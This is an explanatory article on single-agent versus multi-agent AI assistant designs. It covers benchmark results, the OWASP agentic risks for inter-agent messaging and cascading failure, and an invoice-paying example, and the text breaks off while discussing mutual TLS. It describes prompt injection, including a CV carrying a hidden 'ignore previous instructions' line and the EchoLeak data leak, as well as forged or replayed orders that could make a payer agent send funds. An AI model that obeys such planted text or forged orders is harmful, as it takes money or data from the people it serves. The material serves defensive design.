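# One agent or several: how the design of a tool-using AI assistant affects message security and cascading failure

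## One agent with tools, several agents, and the two risks at issue

A tool-using AI assistant is a language model that can call software functions, known as tools, such as web search, a mailbox or a payment service. A developer can give every tool to one agent, which then makes all the decisions, or divide the work among several agents that send each other messages. The choice affects accuracy, running costs and security. With several agents, an attacker may be able to forge a message between two of them, and an error in one agent's output can spread to the next. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software security risks, includes both problems in its list for AI agents, as insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08).

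### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software on a user's own machine.

The program first assembles a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, the numbered units of text that a model processes, and the model produces new tokens in response. Those tokens form either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program, not the model, executes the call. It then appends the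 output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool request.

A model's context is the text it receives with each query. The context grows with every call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls before it replies to the user. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one query. When a conversation in Codex passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them, and the agent continues from that list.

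Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations. In slightly simplified notation, with hₜ for the agent's history at step t:

aₜ = π(hₜ)  oₜ = E(aₜ)  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The history starts with only the task description. The decision function π, which is the language model, uses the history to choose an action aₜ. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and the operation ⊕ appends both to the history. The equations have no term for how much to trust an observation. A page from the open web, an email from a stranger and a row from the company's database all enter the history by the same operation.

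The prompt lists the model's tools, with each tool's name, a short description and the parameters it accepts. Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools, including tools that other people have written and host. An MCP server, the program that offers these tools, can change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

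### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system by four components: a set of agents, the environment they share, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy (how the system combines results and when it stops). A system with one agent is a single-agent design, even if the agent uses many tools or reviews its own work, because it makes all its decisions in one sequential loop. The design is multi-agent if there are two or more agents, each with its own context. The researchers compare five arrangements, which they chose to separate the effect of a central coordinator from the effect of direct contact between workers.

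| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | How the final result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No messages between agents | The agent produces it |
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs together |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and each of its subagents, in both directions | The orchestrator reviews and combines the subagents' work over one or more rounds |
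| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | The agents debate in rounds and settle on a consensus |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised form, with some messages directly between subagents | The orchestrator combines the work after both kinds of exchange |

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns subtasks to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares the centralised form to a hub with spokes and the decentralised form to a mesh. An orchestrator with ten subagents has ten links, while ten agents that can all message one another have 45.

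In the independent arrangement, the aggregator does not compare the agents' answers or put them to a vote. Kim and colleagues designed it this way so that any gain over a single agent would have to come from parallel work, not from one agent catching another's mistake.

In practice, the messages often pass through a broker, software that stores and delivers them. Microsoft's developer guide *Message-Driven Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a pattern in which the orchestrator breaks a request into subtasks and publishes a command for each specialised agent. Each agent does its work and publishes a reply, usually with an identifier that links it to the command. The orchestrator can send several commands at once and wait for all the replies, or it can run the agents in a chain, where each needs the previous one's output. Replies may arrive late or out of order, and some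 brokers deliver the same message twice, so Microsoft advises developers to build agents so that a repeated message has no further effect.

Agents from different organisations need a common format before they can do this. Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for that purpose. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* examines the protocol for weaknesses. Under A2A, an agent presents itself to others through a standard description called an agent card. Broadly, A2A links agents to each other, whereas MCP links an agent to its tools.

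### Where one agent ends and several begin

Real software doesn't fit these categories neatly. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a different main distinction, between workflows, in which a developer's code fixes the path through a series of model calls, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps. One workflow is prompt chaining, where each model call processes the previous call's output. For example, one call writes marketing copy and the next translates it. Anthropic also counts as a workflow a design in which a central model splits up a task, delegates the parts and combines the results, even though that model decides on the subtasks as it goes. Kim and colleagues would class much the same design as a centralised multi-agent system. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers direct agents by code or leave the decisions to the model, and many real systems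 do some of each, according to Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent*.

A subagent can also look exactly like a tool. The orchestrator runs the same loop as when it calls a search engine, sending a request and getting text back, but a second model handles the request, with its own context and possibly its own tools. In other systems, information passes between agents without any messages. For example, a developer may start many copies of one agent on the same disk, and one copy may read a file that another has written.

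The distinction that matters for message security and the spread of errors is whether one model's output becomes the input of another model that can itself act. A subagent behind a tool call meets this condition because its answer shapes what the orchestrator does next. If the subagent has tools of its own, the condition also holds in the other direction, because the orchestrator's request shapes what the subagent does. The translation step in the marketing example doesn't meet the condition, because that model only produces text, but the pipeline would meet it if the translation then went to a model with access to the company's mailing list. Copies that share a disk meet it as soon as one reads another's file. The file is then an inter-agent channel (any path by which one agent's output becomes another's input), as a message queue would be. An agent that continues from a summary of its own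 earlier work has no such channel, since only one agent is involved.

Kim and colleagues count the independent arrangement as multi-agent, but its aggregator only joins the agents' texts together. No agent acts on another's output unless a further model uses the merged result.

### Prompt injection

The loop is vulnerable to prompt injection whether it has one agent or several. In this attack, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent may follow that text as an instruction. The Record reports an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system that reads applications to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the CV.

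The name recalls an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name on a web form. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes the standard remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data apart so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as instructions. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single sequence of tokens, which includes both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email.

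Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. In Codex, each message in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight its content should have. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists other approaches, including software that detects injection attempts, training that makes a model favour genuine instructions, and labels that tell the model which passages are data. The agency objects that all of these impose a distinction on a technology that has none built in. They may well make attacks rarer, but they do not guarantee protection as a parameterised query does. In a passage that appears in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency says that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

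The NCSC therefore proposes that developers treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the harm an injection can do depends heavily on which powers the deceived agent holds, and the division of tools among agents determines those powers.

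### The OWASP list and its two entries

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a community of volunteers and companies, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December 2025. The project had already produced a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection in first place. Entries in the new list carry the prefix ASI, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the group within the project that drew them up.

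In a press release the next day, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) described more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. A review board that included people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, then evaluated the result. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the effort, add in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that an early public draft drew thousands of comments.

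The list is therefore based on expert judgement informed by incidents, not on a count of them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI07 or ASI08. For the first entry, on agents whose goals an attacker redirects, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an office assistant to leak data.

The slides *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly define both risks, in wording still marked as a release candidate. ASI07 covers exchanges between agents that lack encryption, authentication or any check on what the messages mean, which lets an attacker tamper with a message, replay an old one or change the receiving agent's goal. ASI08 covers a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm as each one acts on it. According to the OWASP wording quoted by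 Adversa AI, a security company, ASI08 concerns how faults spread and grow. Their origin is a separate matter, so an honest misreading of a number can set off a cascade just as an attack can.

### An assistant that pays invoices

To compare the two designs, suppose a company wants an assistant to handle its supplier invoices. The assistant must read suppliers' emails, check each invoice against the order and the bank details in the company's records, and pay those that match. One supplier emails to ask for €4,200 for order 1183 and gives a bank account for the payment.

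Version A is one agent with three tools. One tool reads the mailbox, another looks up orders and supplier details, and the third sends payments. The agent's context begins with the company's instructions and the tool descriptions. The agent calls the mailbox tool, and the program appends the supplier's email to the context. The agent then calls the records tool with the order number, and the program appends the agreed price and the bank account on file. If both match the email, the agent calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation and reports to the finance department. By then the email, the company's records and the payment are all in the same context.

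Version B has the same tools and four agents. A reader holds the mailbox tool, a checker holds the records tool and a payer holds the payment tool. The fourth agent, the orchestrator, has none of these tools and only gives tasks to the others, so the arrangement is centralised. Each step needs the one before it, so the agents work in a chain. The orchestrator asks the reader for the next invoice, and the reader replies with the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the account. The orchestrator passes these details to the checker, which looks up the order and reports whether they match. If they do, the orchestrator tells the payer how much to send and to which account, and the payer confirms.

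Processing one invoice in version B takes three requests and three replies, all in ordinary prose. Each point where one agent passes work or results to another is called a handoff. Only the reader has the supplier's email in its context. The orchestrator has the reader's account of the email, and the checker and the payer each have what the orchestrator wrote to them and the results of their own tool calls.

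## Accuracy and cost of one agent and of several with equal compute

The agents in version B of the invoice assistant have to write requests and replies to one another, which version A avoids. In June 2025, two AI companies gave opposite advice on whether to use several agents. Anthropic described how it had built a research assistant out of several agents, while Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an article called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". By Anthropic's own measurement, which Kim and colleagues cite, its design used 15 times more tokens than an ordinary chat. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) interpret Anthropic as arguing that much of the apparent advantage of several agents comes from this extra computation. If that is right, a single agent might do as well with the same number of tokens,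 so a fair comparison has to give both designs the same token budget.

### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement of agents the same instructions, tools and computing budget, and varied only the model and the way the agents worked together. Their December 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to 260 configurations in their *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

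The experiments used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models have since replaced all nine. The four original benchmarks were Finance-Agent (financial questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes), BrowseComp-Plus (research across many websites), WorkBench (office work such as email and scheduling) and PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft). The journal version added SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). These two were run on only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then.

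The independent and decentralised arrangements had three agents. The centralised one had three subagents and an orchestrator.

### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

The results on the four original benchmarks, averaged over the models, differ widely:

| Benchmark | Single-agent success rate | Best multi-agent arrangement | Worst multi-agent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
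| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In finance, for example, a gain of 80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

Kim and colleagues looked through the records of individual runs to see why the results for finance and planning differed so much. A single agent working on a financial question searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and didn't get far into any of them. With an orchestrator, several subagents could investigate at once. In a post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues give the example of separate agents that analyse revenue trends, cost structures and market comparisons simultaneously.

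In the Minecraft crafting benchmark, by contrast, all four multi-agent arrangements did worse than the single agent. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall, which took three turns. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. But looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two jobs added little besides messages.

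Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Finance and PlanCraft scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42, so general difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. They conclude that dependence between steps matters more: several agents help when the parts of a task can proceed separately, but get in the way when each step depends on the one before it.

On SWE-bench Verified, every multi-agent arrangement did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. On Terminal-Bench, the independent arrangement did 2% better than one agent and the centralised arrangement did 19% worse. These results are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, and a typical 95% confidence interval extends 20 percentage points in either direction.

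### What coordination cost

Gains on some benchmarks nearly offset losses on others. The average success rates of the single agent and the three arrangements whose agents communicate are within three percentage points of each other, but their costs differ widely. A turn here is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Average turns per task | Tokens per success (single agent = 1) |
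|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 2.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.0 |

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fit to these averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They argue that, under a fixed budget, each agent's share of the reasoning becomes very small beyond three or four agents. That limit depends on the model. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

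In the centralised arrangement, giving some roles to a cheaper model lowered accuracy. Seven such mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus scored on average 12.6 percentage points below a team made up entirely of the stronger model. Where the researchers tested both assignments, accuracy was higher with the stronger model as the subagents than as the orchestrator. GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano reached 19%, GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 reached 21%, and a team of only GPT-5 agents reached 34%.

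These token counts also suggest that the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of steps and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. But their settings allowed a single agent at most ten steps, while a centralised system could run three subagents for three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 steps before counting the orchestrator's own. And if the centralised system succeeded as often as the single agent but used 3.1 times as many tokens per success, it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Perhaps the matching covered only reasoning tokens and left out messages and tool results. Either way, the 80.8% gain in finance may come partly from using more compute, not only from dividing the work. Tran and Kiela raise the same problem about earlier comparisons.

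### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues wanted a rule that would tell a developer in advance whether more agents would help. They fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the capability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the task and several measures of coordination. In this model, the part of the prediction that depends directly on the number of agents n is:

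(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's success rate, expressed as standard deviations above or below the average. The bracket is positive when P is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent success rate of roughly 45%. More agents therefore raise the predicted score below that rate and lower it above that rate. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

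The exact position of the threshold is uncertain because it depends on the 0.040, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236, which measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves, lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble each other. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and the correction raised the term's p-value from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains significant when it enters the model by itself. But that term is positive, which indicates that teams also do well on tasks that one agent does well, a different and less surprising claim.

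The better evidence for the threshold comes from the two added benchmarks, where it correctly predicted whether coordination would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). It has exceptions elsewhere, such as on WorkBench, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, well above the 45% threshold, but the decentralised arrangement still did a little better. In the journal article, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

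They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent, and the best team of GPT-5.2 agents scored 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. This fits the rule, since GPT-5.2 started at the 45% threshold and gained the least. The full formula was less accurate. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but centralised and decentralised teams scored highest.

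The formula's overall fit also weakened as the experiment grew. It explained 51.3% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to in the first version, but 37.3% in the journal version, or 41.3% with a measure of capability based on the agents' own tasks. A much simpler formula that includes only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula correctly identifies the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but those configurations come from benchmarks also used to fit it.

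### Whether more tools make coordination harder

The December preprint reported that dividing a task among agents hurts performance most when the task involves many tools. It attributed this to each agent having only a share of the budget, which leaves too little to work out how to use a complicated set of tools. The finding would matter for an assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar, several databases and a payment service.

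The later analysis gives this claim much less support. The statistical term behind it shrank from −0.330 to −0.096, and its p-value was 0.205 after correction for the number of benchmarks. Its sign is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The term multiplies the number of tools by an efficiency score, so a negative coefficient, taken on its own, would mean that efficient designs perform relatively worse as tools are added. That would put the single agent, by far the most efficient design, at a disadvantage. On WorkBench, which had the most tools of any benchmark (16), a decentralised team came out slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues recommend that arrangement for tasks with many tools and now describe the effect as a directional pattern. Their data don't show whether a large set of tools favours one agent or several.

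### The error amplification factor

The study also found that independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×", while centralised coordination contains this to 4.4×, and people often cite this result as evidence that multi-agent systems are unreliable. In the Google Research post, Kim and colleagues described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent agents don't give 17 times as many wrong answers, although that description can suggest they do. The revised paper distinguishes two factors.

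The task-level factor compares failure rates. If P is the share of tasks that a system completes successfully, its error rate is E = 1 − P, and the factor is:

A(task) = E(multi-agent) / E(single agent)

A factor above 1 means that the multi-agent system fails more often than the single agent. The average success rates above imply failure rates of 63.0% for the independent arrangement and 53.4% for the single agent, which give a factor of about 1.18. The factor for the centralised arrangement is almost exactly 1. Kim and colleagues put the general range at about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor could not reach 17, because a team that failed every task would fail only about 1.87 times as often as the single agent.

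The 17.2 and 4.4 are values of a trace-level factor, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in the records of each run. The factor is 1.0 by definition for the single agent, 4.4 for the centralised arrangement, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for the decentralised and 17.2 for the independent.

Even this definition fits the independent arrangement poorly. Its agents exchange no messages, the same paper records no coordination failures for it, and it took only 58% more turns than the single agent. Those results are hard to reconcile with a 17-fold increase in work caused by failed coordination, so it is safest to treat the factor as a rough ranking of how well each arrangement contains mistakes.

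The much smaller figure of 4.6% in the same preprint comes from a third measure, for which Kim and colleagues counted factual errors. Independent agents, which have no reviewer, made 4.6% more of these errors than a single agent. In the other three arrangements, which include some form of review, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. The reduction was largest in finance, at 31.4%, where structured numerical answers are easier to check.

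Review helps on all three measures, but the size of the benefit differs enough between them to change a design decision. A team that makes 4.6% more factual errors might be acceptable if it works faster, but one that makes 17 times as many would not be.

The trace-level factor also has a modest role in the statistical analysis. It does not predict success by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools, but it does in combination with the single agent's score. A high factor goes with worse results mainly on tasks that one agent already handles well. This link remains significant after correction for the number of benchmarks (p = 0.030).

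### Which errors an orchestrator catches

To classify the errors, Kim and colleagues started from the taxonomy in "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). It lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, grouped into poor task specification, misalignment between agents and failure to verify results. The models of that time are now old, but the groups are still useful because they separate mistakes any agent could make from those that need at least two.

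An orchestrator most often prevented the omission of something established earlier, such as a name, a relationship or a fact about the current state. These omissions occurred in 15.8–25.2% of cases at baseline and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Logical contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Numerical errors that accumulate through rounding or unit conversion fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%.

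Coordination also creates errors that a single agent cannot make. Agents misread each other's messages, take on conflicting tasks or disagree about the current state. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in the centralised arrangement, 3.2% in the decentralised one and 12.4% in the hybrid, which has extra links between subagents. Numerical errors also rose in the hybrid, to 26.4%, as rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent. Additional routes for messages can therefore cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer.

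### The data processing inequality

When one agent passes its work to another, it has to compress what it knows into a message, and facts can go missing, as they did in these results. Tran and Kiela use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to show what this compression can lose.

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context that a single agent would have, and M the message that one agent in a team writes from C for the next. Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowledge of C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is:

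I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

A message written from a context can contain less information about the answer than the context did, but never more. Suppose the supplier's email in the invoice example mentions that a credit from an earlier order has not been deducted from the €4,200. If the reader passes on only the supplier, the order number, the amount and the account, the orchestrator cannot learn about the credit from that message. In version A, the agent still has the sentence about the credit in its context when it decides whether to pay.

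Tran and Kiela then move from information to mistakes. Let Pₑ(C) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule could achieve from the full context, and Pₑ(M) the lowest it could achieve from the message. They show that:

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

A single agent with the full context can do at least as well as the team. It could write the same message and then apply whatever rule the receiving agent would have used, making exactly the same mistakes as the team. Its best strategy can't be worse than this one.

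The result is solid, but it rests on strong assumptions. The message must come from C alone, so if a subagent searches the web or queries a database, the inequality doesn't apply unless C includes everything the subagent found. For a large research task, that may be more than fits in one context window. The second inequality also concerns the best possible decision rule, whereas real language models overlook things in long contexts. Finally, the derivation doesn't include the token budget, so any claim that one agent does better with the same number of tokens needs experimental support.

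### Results by token budget

Tran and Kiela therefore tested the claim with questions that require several linked facts to answer. They took the questions from two existing sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each design had the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model produces while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer.

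The single agent spent the whole allowance in one attempt. The five multi-agent designs divided it up:

- In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In the parallel-subtask design, workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- In the parallel-role design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all consider the full question.
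- In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

Average accuracy across all the models and both sets of questions was as follows:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
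| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average accuracy at every token limit except 100, where Tran and Kiela say that neither kind of system reasons usefully. Its lead is clearest at 1,000 tokens. By 10,000 tokens, the lead has nearly disappeared against every design except the sequential and parallel-subtask ones.

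At high limits, the single agent often stopped early, so it used fewer tokens than the multi-agent systems with the same limit. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent used 1,307 on average and got 26.3% of the questions right. The ensemble had the same accuracy but used 5,571 tokens. Debate used 4,061 and got 24.0% right.

In some combinations, several agents were more accurate than one. On MuSiQue, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any design at five of the six token limits, including 47.0% against 41.9% for the ordinary single agent at 5,000 tokens. When Tran and Kiela instructed the single agent to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before it answered, its accuracy rose to 45.5%, which closed much of that gap.

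The Gemini results need some caution because Google treats the thinking budget as guidance, not a strict limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at a nominal 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the reported token counts were similar for both designs, but the sequential team produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. The team may therefore have had a larger budget in practice. The limits held for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, so the single agent's advantage over the sequential team is easier to trust in those results.

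Tran and Kiela also compared the questions on which the two designs disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 MuSiQue questions, and the reverse was true on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of its 72 failures, so information can also be lost without a handoff.

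### When several agents read better than one

The inequality assumes that a single agent can use everything in its context. Tran and Kiela drop this assumption and write C̃ for the part of the context the agent can use in practice. The message M still can't contain more information than C, but it may contain more than C̃. A team that filters a confusing context into a clear message could therefore do better than a single agent that uses the whole context poorly.

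They tested this on Qwen3 with a limit of 1,000 tokens. They damaged the model's finished reasoning in one of four ways, then had the model answer from the damaged version. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent remained ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking parts of the text produced a similar reversal. When they deleted text, the single agent was still slightly ahead at the heaviest level, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

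So several agents helped when the context was badly corrupted, but not when it was merely incomplete or somewhat cluttered. Random tokens are an artificial kind of damage, though. A long email thread with contradictory figures, or a context that has grown over hundreds of tool calls, might affect a model quite differently. Tran and Kiela tested neither, and their experiment did not include tools.

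That omission probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the finance results of Kim and colleagues. The agents in Tran and Kiela's teams had only the question and the model's own knowledge to work with. The subagents in Finance-Agent could search for filings that no other agent had read. Their messages brought new information into the orchestrator's context, and the gain from finding it far outweighed the loss from summarising it. When a developer divides a task, a subagent that collects new information may be worth the handoff, but one that only reconsiders what another agent has already seen usually isn't, unless its job is to check for errors.

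### Agents as colleagues

In both experiments, the agents work together in a prescribed way. Agents have done poorly in tests where they had to manage more of the cooperation themselves. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues tested coding agents in pairs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, she says that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. She attributes this to a lack of social intelligence, not of coding skill. Human programmers tell each other what they have finished, divide up responsibilities and check each other's work, and in her view current models do not do this reliably.

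Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight widely used models in a turn-based environment where helping another agent had no downside and the instructions explicitly asked the models to help. More capable models were not more cooperative. Some models failed because they were not competent enough to coordinate, and an explicit protocol roughly doubled their performance. Others were able to help but didn't, and small incentives for sharing information improved their results.

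*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the open world, where agents will face varied situations and need to communicate flexibly. This objection is reasonable for agents that belong to different organisations and have not worked together before. It is weaker inside one company's invoice system, where the same few kinds of message recur every day and the developer knows in advance what each should contain.

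*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes another experiment, in which the task was to decide what a simulated Mars rover should do next. One design divided the work by specialism, much as version B does, with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. In the other, a single model received all the information. The single model used far fewer tokens and responded much faster. Its decisions were also slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Specialisation brought no measurable benefit, and both designs were poor at identifying hazards.

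### What the invoice assistant would pay for each design

Each step in handling an invoice depends on the previous one, so the task is more like crafting a diorite wall than researching a company's finances.

If nothing goes wrong, version A queries the model four times, once each to request the email, the records and the payment, and once to write the report. Version B queries it ten times, because the orchestrator makes four queries, three to instruct the subagents and one to report, and each of the three subagents makes two, one to call its tool and one to write its reply. The relative difference in tokens is probably smaller, since each subagent has a short context while the single agent's context grows with every step. Still, the six additional queries produce no information about the invoice that version A lacks.

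The checker in version B never sees the supplier's email, so it might not reduce factual errors as the reviewer in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. If the reader copies the amount wrongly, the checker will probably notice that it doesn't match the order, but it has nothing to compare if the reader leaves out the sentence about a credit. A reviewer with access to the original email would catch more errors, but it would need a longer context and would be another agent exposed to whatever the supplier wrote.

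If 200 invoices arrive at the end of the month, the company can run several copies of version A at once and give each a share. The work gets done sooner, as in the parallel parts of the finance benchmark, and the agents exchange no messages because no copy reads another's output. Accuracy and cost therefore give the company little reason to prefer version B for this task. The reason to choose it would have to be security, since keeping the payment tool away from the agent that reads strangers' emails may be worth six extra queries.

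## Forged, altered and replayed messages between agents

In version B of the invoice assistant, the payer acts on orders from the orchestrator and never reads a supplier's email. Anyone who can forge such an order, alter a real one in transit or resend an old one may be able to take the company's money without planting anything in an email.

Sotiropoulos writes that these attacks, which fall under ASI07, target the internal channels agents use to exchange plans and results. Security companies that explain the entry to customers describe a wider problem. For example, SecureFlag's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication Vulnerability in LLM* also includes shared memory and discovery services (which agents use to find each other) among the channels at risk, and it includes blocked messages among the attacks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that spoofed messages have misdirected entire clusters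 of agents, but they give no example, so the best evidence comes from analyses of protocols and surveys of public agents.

### Who sent the order

Suppose each agent in version B runs as a separate program and a broker carries the messages. The orchestrator publishes an instruction to pay €4,200 to a given account for order 1183. The payer's program takes the message from a queue and adds it to the payer's context, and the payer calls the payment tool.

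If the program accepts every message in the queue, anyone with permission to publish there can order a payment. That might include a contractor whose access nobody revoked, or a compromised program elsewhere in the company. A line naming the orchestrator as the sender doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can write the same line.

The usual defense is mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity with a secret key before they exchange messages. Many networks do this with mutual TLS, which extends the protocol behind secure websites by requiring the visitor, as well as the website, to prove its identity.

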